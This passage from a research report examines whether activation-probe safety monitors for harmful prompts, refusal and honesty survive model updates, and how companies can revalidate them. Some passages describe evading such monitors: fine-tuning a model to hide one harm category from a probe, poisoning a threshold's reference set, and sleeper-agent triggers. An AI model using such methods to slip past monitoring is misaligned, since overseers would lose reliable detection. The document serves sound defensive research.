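The contrast is plausible because quantization is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. It also doesn't depend on the exact cutoff of 0.05, since with any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, the rate of large drops stayed below 7% for quantization as a whole and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. But the 2,520 cases are much weaker evidence than 2,520 independent experiments would be, because they come from only two models, and the separate and merged adapters failed in almost exactly the same cases.

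How often probes had a large drop depended on the property they detected. Across all the updates, 57.1% of privacy probes had one, compared with 35.9% for harmfulness, 21.0% for high stakes and 7.9% for refusal. In a smaller check on 12 cases, probes that read the model's response lost more (0.082) than probes that read the prompt (0.030). An honesty monitor usually has to read the response, so the results for prompts may understate how much it would lose.

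In most cases the updates moved the information without destroying it. Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cases, and these probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried realignment, which uses unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones and then applies the frozen probe.

Of 216 cases in this test, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired them all. Duan uses a lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if it regains half of its lost AUROC or rises above 0.70, but the average results were much better. Privacy probes averaged 0.855 before the update and between 0.853 and 0.861 after realignment, while harmfulness probes averaged 0.951 before and between 0.954 and 0.958 after. Maps that Duan fitted to shuffled pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence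 between the two versions. Anchored probes, which need no map, lost less AUROC than ordinary ones when Bakker and Louizos tested them on similar updates.

### A large rotation with little loss of accuracy

Tsatsos tested heavier updates, using four base models that their developers had trained only to continue text. Each has two successors: the developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation. Tsatsos trained a probe for unsafe prompts in each base model and applied it unchanged to both successors.

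The training prompts came from XSTest, a collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts designed to identify models that refuse too readily. The safe prompts contain the same alarming words as the unsafe ones. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is paired with "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos always tested probes on types of prompt that were not in their training data.

To measure how much an update changed the activations, Tsatsos calculated each model's safety direction, which points from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones. The angles in the table are between the base model's safety direction and its successor's. The other figures are AUROCs.

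| Base model | Probe in the base model | Distilled: angle | Distilled: frozen probe | Distilled: new probe | Chat: angle | Chat: frozen probe | Chat: new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
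| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The safety direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the frozen probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The true losses could be somewhat larger. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval includes losses of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the test rounds share most of their training data.

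The rotation was not specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 other directions the same way from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation turned most of them by similar amounts. The size of the angle did not predict the loss of accuracy.

### What the angle predicts

A simple model shows how much worse a frozen probe should perform after a rotation. Suppose that the successor's activations on safe and unsafe prompts form two normally distributed clouds, each with standard deviation σ in every direction, and that their centres are a distance D apart. Let u′ be the unit vector pointing from one centre to the other, u the unit vector in the direction that the frozen probe reads, and θ the angle between them.

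1. The best probe reads along u′. The average scores of the two classes differ by D, so their separation in standard deviations is d = D/σ.
2. Along u, the averages differ by D(u·u′) = D cos θ. The spread is still σ, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction.
3. The frozen probe therefore has a separation of (D/σ) cos θ, which is a share cos θ of the best probe's.
4. For normal distributions with equal spread, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), so a given separation can be converted into an AUROC and back.

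A rotation of 30 degrees would leave the frozen probe with 87% of the new probe's separation. The next table compares the predicted AUROCs with the results for the distilled models. The predictions come from multiplying the new probe's separation by cos θ.

| Distilled from | cos θ | Share of separation kept | AUROC predicted from the angle | AUROC of the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.833 | 0.875 |
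| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.886 | 0.897 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.932 | 0.942 |

The frozen probes did better than the angle predicts in all four models. They lost so little compared with the base model partly because the updates made the two classes easier to separate. A new probe scored higher in every successor than the original probe did in the base model, and this gain made up for some of what the frozen probe missed. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar gain for truth probes, which made fewer errors in the fine-tuned versions of OLMo-3 than in the base model.

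This does not explain why the frozen probes kept more than a fraction cos θ of the successor's own separation. The simple model must be wrong somewhere, and it assumes that clouds of activations are round, which real ones are not. For example, the vector between the class centres might be (3, 0) in the base model and (3, 2) in the successor, a rotation of 34 degrees. The frozen probe uses only the first number, on which each class has a standard deviation of 1. The separation on that number is 3 in both models, so the probe's AUROC stays at 0.98.

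A new probe could also use the second number. If that number's standard deviation is also 1, the clouds are round and the best possible separation is √(3² + 2²) = 3.6. The frozen probe keeps 83% of this, which matches the cosine. If the standard deviation is 2, the second number is less useful, so the best separation is √(3² + 1²) = 3.2 and the frozen probe keeps 95%.

Tsatsos likewise suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions the probe does not read. This explanation is tentative because it rests on four models. In the chat models, the share the probes kept was sometimes above and sometimes below the cosine.

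### Alarming words and harmful requests

A probe that still works after an update may have been detecting the wrong thing from the start. Tsatsos therefore compared the probes with text-only classifiers. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, while the probes in the base models had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931. Both classes in XSTest use alarming words, so this gap is good evidence that the probes detect more than vocabulary.

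The evidence was weaker on prompts from OR-Bench, another test of excessive refusal. Tsatsos used 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's automated moderation classed as benign, and 655 that it classed as toxic. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. For Llama, the advantage was only 0.03. As before, the updates did little damage to the probes' ranking of prompts, changing the AUROC by −0.015 to +0.053.

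At their default threshold, the probes in the base models flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but alarming prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they respond partly to the appearance of harm. In the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the alarming prompts. A company that checked only the AUROC would have seen almost no change, even though the probes would have flagged harmless requests from many more of its users.

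### A stable ranking and a moving threshold

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, by Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim, examines 16 updates between publicly released versions of models with up to 9 billion parameters. Shire and Kim tested two of the updates on two datasets, for a total of 18 main tests. In the older version of each model, they trained a probe to detect harmful prompts, chose the layer where it worked best, and set a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the newer version.

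The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in these tests, and no probe needed attention by Duan's criteria. But the false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in another. The table gives examples. DPO (direct preference optimisation) is a later stage of training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

| Update | False-positive rate, relative to before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
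|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 times | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 times | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models | 3.2 times | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 times | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 1.05 times | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
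| Mistral-7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 times | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of 17.4 is a little higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01 because Shire and Kim calculated a ratio for each of many random splits of the prompts and then averaged the ratios.

This can happen without a change in ranking. If benign scores follow a normal curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If an update then raises every benign score by about 1.3 standard deviations and the threshold stays where it was, the threshold is only about 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and the false-positive rate rises to about 15%.

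Harmful prompts also scored higher. The share above the threshold rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, which means the mean rose by about 1.07 standard deviations if the scores are normally distributed. Because benign prompts' scores rose by a similar amount, harmful prompts still scored above benign ones about as often as before.

A change in the spread of the scores also matters, because a strict threshold lies far out in the tail. If the average score rose by half a standard deviation and the spread stayed the same, a false-positive rate of 1% would rise to 3.4%. If the spread also grew by 30%, the rate would be 8.0%, and if it shrank by 30%, the rate would fall to 0.5%. When Shire and Kim used only the change in the average to account for the new false-positive rate, they came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in 73.0% of 63 tests. When they also used the change in spread, this rose to 90.5%.

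Most of the failures would annoy users more than endanger anyone, because the probes flagged more benign prompts as well as more harmful ones. The update of Mistral's chat model from version 0.1 to 0.2 had the opposite effect, halving the probe's detection rate while lowering its AUROC by only 0.004. A company using the probe could easily miss this, since the only visible sign would be fewer alarms.

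Overall similarity between the two versions' activations was no better at predicting whether a probe would fail. When Llama-3 was updated to Llama-3.1, the false-positive rate more than tripled, even though a standard similarity index was at least 0.993 at every layer, where 1 means the examples are arranged identically.

The purpose of the fine-tuning also mattered. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B on general instructions and on safety data. After 25 training steps, the probe's false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times its target with one of the safety datasets. The safety training moved the average activation almost at right angles to the probe's direction, but so far that the small component along that direction still raised the scores. They ran each kind of training only once, so the exact ratios may not be typical.

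### Repairing the threshold

The simplest repair is to set the threshold again. The company runs stored benign prompts through the updated model, scores them with the frozen probe, and chooses a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the normal-curve example, the threshold would move from 2.33 to about 3.63. This requires no new labels, because the company already knows the stored prompts are benign.

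Shire and Kim reset the threshold using 1,000 stored prompts in nine of their tests. In eight of those tests, the false-positive rate had at least doubled after the update. Resetting the threshold brought the rates in all nine to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target, but it does not restore the old detection rate. In the Mistral base-to-chat update, the probe flagged 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% afterwards with the new threshold. The stored prompts must also resemble the real traffic. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which resetting the threshold on benign prompts from a different source left the false-positive rate off target.

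Realignment worked very well in Duan's tests but was less reliable here. It preserved the AUROC, but the updates had hardly changed that. Shire and Kim examined 27 combinations of model and update. With a map fitted by ridge regression, the false-positive rate was more than a factor of 1.5 away from its target in all 27. With a map that could only rotate the activations, it was that far off in 13. The false-positive rate depends on the few benign prompts with the highest scores, and a map can misplace these even when it puts most prompts back in the right order. After a realignment, a company therefore still has to measure the false-positive rate and may have to reset the threshold.

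### Why the three studies differ

Tsatsos's results differ from Shire and Kim's mostly because of the choice of metric. Both studies found that the ranking of prompts was preserved. Where Tsatsos also measured behaviour at a fixed threshold, the frozen probes raised more false alarms in the distilled models, which agrees with Shire and Kim's findings. Duan's results are harder to reconcile with these, because the ranking itself often deteriorated in that study.

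The choice of layer may be part of the explanation. Duan's figures combine six layers, including early ones, whereas the other two studies chose a layer where the probe worked well. When Shire and Kim looked at other layers, they found falls in AUROC of up to 0.106. But in eight of the ten combinations of update and dataset they examined this way, the largest fall at any layer was below 0.05, so the choice of layer can't be the whole explanation.

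The token position may matter more. Duan read the last token of the formatted prompt, just before the model begins its answer, while Shire and Kim averaged over all the tokens of the text or of the user's message, and Tsatsos averaged over the last eight. *Represented but misread* (2026) used probes that detect who wrote a text to compare these positions. As measured by the probes, fine-tuning left the activations at the text almost unchanged, but it reorganised the information at the position where the answer forms, and in some models made it harder to read. When Shire and Kim used the last position in a side test, the AUROC for OLMo-2 fell by 0.048, whereas it had risen slightly with the average over tokens. That test also used a different layer, so the position may not be the only cause.

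The rates of large drops also overstate how much Duan's four properties differ in fragility. The lower a property's AUROC was before the update, the more fragile it appeared. Those AUROCs were 0.848 for privacy, 0.946 for harmfulness, 0.983 for high stakes and 0.993 for refusal. The same proportional loss of separation between the classes lowers AUROC less when it starts near its maximum. If an update removed a fifth of the separation, a privacy probe's AUROC would fall by 0.053, which counts as a large drop, but a refusal probe's would fall by only 0.018.

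Converting the median AUROCs into separations gives a fairer comparison. On this scale, the privacy probes lost about 31% of their separation, the harmfulness and high-stakes probes about 12% each, and the refusal probes about 8%. Privacy therefore seems more fragile, perhaps because some of the adapters changed how the model handles personal information, but the other three properties were similar. The refusal probe also used prompts from XSTest, so the most stable result in Duan's study and the stable results in Tsatsos's come from the same kind of data.

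The kind of update matters in more ways than the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning. Several studies of the OLMo models, whose developers publish the intermediate stages of training, suggest that the first fine-tuning of a base model causes most of the change:

- In Shire and Kim's tests, the false-positive rate rose to 5.9 times its old level after supervised fine-tuning, and then changed by only 5% and 6% in the next two stages. The format of the prompts also changed at the first step.
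- *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined probes for whether a model treats a prompt as a test. The probe directions in the fine-tuned stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 and 0.83 with those in the base models, depending on the model's size.
- *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) trained new probes at each stage for information that the model had to keep track of in its prompt. Their accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off.

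Training a probe on a chat model does not guarantee that it will keep working after an update. Both models in Duan's study were already chat models, and small adapters still caused large drops in probe performance. An adapter that teaches one narrow task may change the activations more than a developer's own later stages of training do. Yet Shire and Kim's adapters reduced the AUROC by a median of only 0.009, compared with 0.037 for Duan's LoRA updates, and Shire and Kim could not determine whether the model, the data or the amount of training explained the difference. Anyone who fine-tunes a monitored model therefore needs to test the probe on that particular update.

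### Inheritance and convergence

A probe's survival through an update is evidence about what the new model inherited from the old one, but it is very weak evidence about whether separately trained models come to represent harmfulness in the same way. In Bakker and Louizos's tests, frozen probes transferred between separately trained models without a map averaged close to chance. If a frozen probe works in another model without a map, the most likely explanation is that the two models share an ancestor and that later training left the ancestor's coordinates largely in place.

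An earlier result that Tsatsos cites fits this explanation. Researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then behave harmfully. A direction that detected the trigger in one sleeper agent also worked in others with different hidden goals if they came from the same base model, but not if they came from a different one.

A successor model inherits spurious correlates along with everything else. Distillation rotated the directions for unrelated labels about as much as the safety direction, so there is no sign that training specifically preserved the representation of harm. The OR-Bench results show that the probes also still responded to alarming words after distillation.

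The comparison between base and chat models also counts against the view that the probes detect a value. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, but base models have no such training. A probe that separates safe from unsafe prompts equally well in both evidently detects something that does not depend on this training. The simplest candidate is information about the prompt, which a model needs both to continue a text about a crime and to refuse to help commit one.

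### When the update changes the property

An update can also change the property a probe is meant to detect, as well as the model's activations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tested a Qwen model before and after fine-tuning on harmful data. The original model refused 87.1% of a set of harmful requests, and the fine-tuned model refused 62.3%. A version fine-tuned on harmless data refused 78.6%, but the set of requests was so small that this smaller drop could be due to chance.

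For a probe that predicts refusal, at least a quarter of the correct labels in this example changed with the update. A frozen probe that still gave every request its old score would be wrong about the requests whose labels changed. Realignment would make this worse, because it is meant to reproduce the old model's activations and with them the probe's old predictions. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts would not reveal the problem, because the affected requests are harmful. The developer has to collect new responses from the updated model and label them.

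A probe for harmful requests is different, because updating the model doesn't change which requests are harmful. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes a case in which DPO training taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire traced the change to particular training examples, and removing them before retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%. In Shire and Kim's tests on the same model family, the DPO stage barely affected the harmfulness probe, which flagged 82.9% of harmful prompts before that stage and 83.7% after.

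If the two studies concern comparable training runs, the probe could still classify these requests as harmful from the model's representations, but the model became more willing to help with some of them. The probe would still be useful for screening requests, but its stable score would not show that the model still avoids harm. Shire and Kim cite a similar finding for compressed models, in which a frozen harmfulness probe kept its AUROC but this did not guarantee that the model still refused.

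Honesty raises a further difficulty, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. Researchers can try to change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented documents written as if a false claim were true. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), this sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially when the claim is implausible.

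Suppose a model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a developer then trains it on documents that say it is Sydney. Before the training, the answer "Sydney" could be a lie. Afterwards, it is an honest mistake if the model now believes it, but may still be a lie if the model has only learned to repeat the documents. A frozen probe that flags the answer in both versions might be good at detecting false statements but poor at detecting lies. To find out, the developer would have to establish what the updated model believes and then relabel its answers.

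## What does a portable monitor need, and what does a new probe for each model cost?

A company that changes its model has to decide whether to keep its old probe, repair it or train a new one. Copying a probe takes no effort. Most of the work is checking that the monitor still works and, if it doesn't, rebuilding the data it depends on.

### Keeping a stated operating point

A monitor is portable to a new model if, without new labels, its false-positive and true-positive rates on a specified kind of traffic stay within limits the company set in advance. For example, a company might require the probe to flag between 0.5% and 2% of benign prompts and at least 60% of harmful ones. The company may reset the threshold or realign the activations, since neither requires new labels.

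A high AUROC on the new model does not meet this standard, even after a threshold reset. In Duan's tests, the AUROC of the high-stakes probes fell by a median of only 0.014 after an update, but the share of high-stakes prompts they detected at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points. The detection figure is rough because each test set contained only about 150 low-stakes prompts, so 1% is only one or two. It still suggests that a small drop in AUROC can accompany a large drop in detection at a strict threshold.

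Portability also depends on the target false-positive rate. In the 18 main tests in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, the rate at least doubled in ten tests when the target was 1% and in five when it was 5%. A company that wants a 1% rate therefore has to test the probe at that target.

### What has to travel with the probe

A probe's weights don't record what the probe should detect or how anyone chose its threshold. To reuse it on another model, a company also needs:

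- a definition of the property, precise enough to settle cases such as a false statement that the model believes
- labelled tests in which known correlates no longer go with the property, such as true answers that break a formatting instruction
- stored reference inputs, which include benign prompts for checking the threshold and ordinary text for realignment
- a rule for choosing the layer and token position, or for aligning the new model's activations with the old ones
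- a procedure for setting the threshold
- a criterion for rejecting the probe.

The company has to keep the text of the reference inputs, because the old scores alone are no use on a new model. Realignment also requires the old model's activations on the same text, so the company should save them before retiring that model.

A portable monitor also has to keep attackers from tampering with the benign prompts used to set its threshold. Shire and Kim added ten harmful prompts, chosen for their high scores, to a reference set of 1,000. A 1% target allows ten of the 1,000 prompts to score above the threshold. Because the ten harmful prompts scored highest, the threshold rose above every benign score, and the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

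The procedure for setting a threshold can be more elaborate than a target of 1%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The false-positive rate on ordinary traffic has 10 times the weight of the rate of missed attacks, and 25 times the weight of the false-positive rate on harmless questions about cybersecurity. A company can apply the same rule to any model, although the resulting threshold will differ between models.

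The company should write down its criterion for rejecting a probe before it sees any results, since people who have spent weeks repairing a probe have a reason to accept a weak one. It also needs test prompts that were not used in any part of the repair, including choosing the layer. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points, chose the best on validation data, and measured its errors on separate test data.

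### A routine for each update

A company can start with the cheapest check and go further only if the monitor still fails:

1. Measure the frozen probe. Run the stored benign prompts through the updated model and count how many the probe flags at the old threshold. Do the same with the labelled harmful prompts, separately for each category of harm. If the rates are within their limits, keep the probe.
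2. Reset the threshold. If the false-positive rate is outside its limits, choose a new threshold from the benign prompts' new scores, then measure both rates on other prompts.
3. Realign the activations if the probe now detects too few harmful prompts. Then measure the rates again and reset the threshold if necessary, because realignment often leaves the false-positive rate off target.
4. Refit. If realignment isn't enough, check that the labels still apply to the updated model, then train a new probe on its activations.
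5. Return to the definition. If a new probe fails too, reconsider whether the labels describe a single property that this model represents.

In Duan's sequence of repairs, realignment comes before score adjustment. That order makes sense if the aim is to restore AUROC, which a new threshold cannot change. A company that cares about the operating point could reset the threshold first, which takes less work and may be enough.

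Counting flags in the first step detects large changes in the false-positive rate much better than recalculating AUROC does. Shire and Kim compared the two checks across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. The count on stored benign prompts identified 93.6% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly raised no alarm in 88.6% of the others. The check based on AUROC identified only 1.9% of the failures.

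Benign prompts cannot show whether the probe has stopped detecting one kind of harm. Shire and Kim fine-tuned models to hide a single category of harmful prompt from the probe. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five training runs succeeded without triggering either the AUROC check or a check on benign scores. A further check on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category detected all three cases. They designed that check after seeing the attack, and an attacker who knew the prompts might evade it.

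A company with dozens of probes may not have time to test them all after a model update. Duan trained a predictor to rank probes by how likely the update was to damage them, using only information available before the update. When there was time to check 30% of the probes, this ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives. The predictor barely beat a simple table of past averages on language models absent from its training data, so it is less useful for new models.

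If refitting fails, the company should check whether it used too few examples or the wrong layer before changing the definition. But some definitions cover several properties. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to detect whether a reply follows the user's instruction. A reply can fail to do this by, for example, refusing without good reason or contradicting a document the user supplied. Probes trained on one kind of failure had a median AUROC of only 0.59 on the other kinds in real data. The same test across different kinds of high-stakes situation gave 0.87. On Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the four models, even 590 examples covering every kind of failure did not produce a working probe for instruction following. A company in this position could try a separate probe for each kind of failure, or accept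 that the model doesn't represent the property in a form a probe can read.

### How many prompts a check needs

Suppose a probe's true false-positive rate is 1% and a company tests it on 1,000 benign prompts. The company should expect 10 flags. The standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000) = 0.0031,

or about 0.3 percentage points. In roughly 19 out of 20 such tests, the probe would flag between 4 and 16 prompts. The company could therefore measure anything from 0.4% to 1.6% even though the probe is exactly on target.

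If an update doubled the true rate to 2%, the probe would still flag 16 prompts or fewer about one time in five, and the company might not notice the change. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error at a rate of 1% falls to 0.1 percentage points. The expected counts are then 100 before the update and 200 after it, and the company is very unlikely to confuse the two.

Resetting the threshold also adds error. If the company sets the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 benign scores, the true false-positive rate varies by about 0.3 percentage points depending on which prompts were sampled. When the company then measures the rate on another 1,000 prompts, the two errors combine to √(0.31² + 0.31²), or about 0.44 points. Measuring it on the original 1,000 would always give 1%, because the threshold was chosen to flag ten of them.

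Checking a stricter false-positive target takes more data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 benign prompts produce 10 false positives on average. Estimating the detection rate requires a separate sample of labelled harmful prompts. If the true detection rate is 60%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 prompts and 2.5 with 400. These calculations assume the prompts are independent, so 1,000 prompts generated from 50 templates would give less reliable estimates than 1,000 independent ones.

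In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared monitors at Anthropic on about 6,500 harmful test prompts. Even with that many prompts, they considered the detection rate at a single false-positive rate too noisy, so they averaged it over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. The average helps in choosing between monitors, but a company still has to measure the detection and false-positive rates at the one threshold it will use.

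### Where the money and time go

A new probe requires labels, extracted activations, fitting, validation and staff time. Published figures cover some of these, mostly as numbers of examples or amounts of computation.

The number of training examples varies widely between studies. Checkervarty had language models write labelled conversations and trained probes on 10 to 590 of them. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, when the prompts described the expected traffic, AUROC for detecting high-stakes situations stopped improving noticeably at 110 to 170 examples. For replies that could harm someone, it levelled off at 110 to 350 examples with three of the four sets of training data. Probes for instruction following needed 350 or more. Cunningham and colleagues trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons. Their data also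 included disguises such as ciphers and jailbreak templates, and they cared about performance at very low false-positive rates. Checkervarty measured AUROC, so detection at a strict threshold might keep improving with more examples than those figures suggest.

The number of examples needed also depends on the model. For harmful replies, the curves levelled off at 170 examples on Mistral-NeMo-12B but were still rising at 590 on Qwen3-8B. A set of examples that was large enough for a company's old model may therefore be too small for its new one.

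Validation often needs more labelled examples than training does. Checkervarty tested the high-stakes probes on 4,408 conversations, at least 25 times as many as the probes needed for training. For the other two properties, two language models had to agree with each intended label, and people checked 30% to 40% of the samples by hand. Checking that share of the 2,054 test conversations for those properties would mean reading about 620 to 820 of them, which would take 20 to 27 hours, assuming two minutes each.

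By comparison, fitting the probe usually takes very little computation. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. Extracting activations from 600 conversations of 1,000 tokens with a 27-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or less than three minutes on a processor that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ per second. If we average the activations from each conversation into one vector of 5,000 numbers, fitting a linear probe with 200 passes over the data takes a few billion operations, roughly ten million times fewer than the extraction. These estimates assume one layer and one well-organised run. Trying many layers multiplies the storage and the fitting, but one pass through the model can supply activations from every layer.

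Long prompts are an exception. If each activation has 5,000 two-byte numbers, a million-token prompt produces 10 gigabytes of activations at a single layer. Kramár and colleagues could not fit such data in their processors' memory and had to keep moving it in and out, which made training 22 times as expensive as with short prompts.

They avoided most of this cost by designing probes that learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. They needed a new design because a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts but 99.1% of those buried in long stretches of code. Their selected probe, which uses the highest-scoring short stretch of text, missed 3.0% of the attacks in long code. A new model often accepts longer prompts than its predecessor, so a company may face the same problem even if its old probe transfers perfectly to short prompts.

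Staff time is the hardest part to estimate. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 people, besides the paper's seven authors, for work on adding probes to production versions of Gemini, but we cannot tell from this how long any of them spent on it. We also cannot tell how much of that work Google would have to repeat for its next model, since much of it presumably went into infrastructure that later probes can use.

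| Part of the cost | Published figures | What a new model requires |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 110 to 590 or more training examples (Checkervarty); about 70,000 (Cunningham and colleagues) | Nothing new if the labels depend only on the text; otherwise new responses and labels |
| Extracting activations | 209 GiB of stored activations and scores for one research project (Shire and Kim) | All of it again |
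| Fitting | 22 times the usual training cost with very long prompts (Kramár and colleagues) | All of it again, but usually cheap |
| Validation | 866 to 4,408 test conversations per property (Checkervarty) | All the measurements again; old labels where they still apply |
| Staff time | No hours or salaries | Checks, decisions and repairs; less new infrastructure |

No one appears to have published the total cost of moving a monitor to a new model, including labels and staff time. Cunningham and colleagues withhold even the computing costs of their monitors, for commercial reasons, and give illustrative values instead.

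### Labels that carry over and labels that don't

The number of labels a company needs often matters less than whether it can reuse them. Labels for harmful requests stay valid when the model changes, so the company can run the same labelled prompts through each new model, extract the activations and fit a new probe without new labelling.

Labels on responses are harder to reuse. Bakker and Louizos collected new responses and labels for every model in their safety tests. A company could avoid this work by running the old model's labelled responses through the new model. The labels would still be correct, since they describe the text, but the activations would come from the new model processing text it didn't generate. A probe trained on those activations might not work as well when the new model generates its own responses.

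New responses can also contain too few examples of what the company wants to detect. When only 1.0% to 4.8% of responses are unsafe, as in some of those tests, a company has to generate and label about 2,100 to 10,000 responses to collect 100 unsafe ones. Bakker and Louizos had to switch to a different group of models for mathematics because several of their original models solved too few problems to train a probe that predicts correct answers.

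Honesty labels take the most work to renew, because they depend on what the model believes as well as on what it says. Suppose a company has 1,000 factual questions. It asks a new model each question five times without any pressure to lie, to find out what the model believes, and then once more with an incentive to deceive. This takes 6,000 responses. If the model answers 700 questions consistently without pressure, and contradicts 30% of those answers under pressure, the company has 210 apparent lies. The next model may know different facts and lie in different situations, so the company can reuse the questions, incentives and scoring rules, but not the labels.

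A small number of new labels can still improve a probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on synthetic conversations, then trained them further on examples of the kind of data the probes would monitor. As few as 32 such examples, half of them high-stakes, improved the probes. Even with 256 new examples, probes trained first on the synthetic data did better than probes trained on the new examples alone.

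This experiment changed the data but not the model, so it does not show that 32 examples are enough to move a probe to a new model. It does suggest that a company should keep its large synthetic dataset, run it through each new model, and spend its labelling budget on a few examples of real traffic. GPT-4o supplied most of the study's labels, and the researchers checked only some of them by hand. This labelling worked because the stakes of a conversation are visible in its text, which isn't true of a model's beliefs.

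### Three policies

A company can refit the probe for every model, reuse the old probe and revalidate it, or use a text classifier, which is a separate model that classifies prompts or responses without using the monitored model's activations.

| | New labels | Access to activations | Cost of running it | Can it use internal states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit for every model | Only if the old ones no longer apply | Yes | Very low | Yes |
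| Carry and revalidate | None for the repair; some to test detection if the old ones no longer apply | Yes | Very low | Yes |
| Text classifier | None for monitoring prompts; perhaps some to check it on new responses | No | Low to high, depending on its size | No |

Refitting the probe for each new model makes sense for a company that changes its model a few times a year, handles a lot of traffic and has labels that depend only on the text. In Cunningham and colleagues' illustrative figures, running a probe takes 0.1% as much computation as the monitored model, compared with 0.6% to 25% for separate classifiers of various sizes. Their best linear probes performed between the classifiers that used 2% and 9%.

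We can use these figures to estimate when a new probe starts to save computation compared with a text classifier. Extracting activations from 70,000 training prompts takes about as much computation as the monitored model uses to read the same number of user prompts. A text classifier with an overhead of 25% uses that much after 280,000 prompts of similar length, which a service with a million prompts a day would receive in about seven hours. Labels and staff time would lengthen the period, but for a large service the classifier's running costs would probably still exceed the cost of building the probe.

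Reusing the old probe is most reasonable for frequent, small updates within one family of models, such as quantization or a further stage of fine-tuning. After such an update, the company often needs only to count the flags and set a new threshold. Reusing a probe between separately trained models is riskier, because even a successful transfer can lower the detection rate considerably. The old probe may still be useful as a temporary monitor while the company collects data for a new one. A company that cannot revalidate the old probe should not reuse it, because it would not know what the alarms mean.

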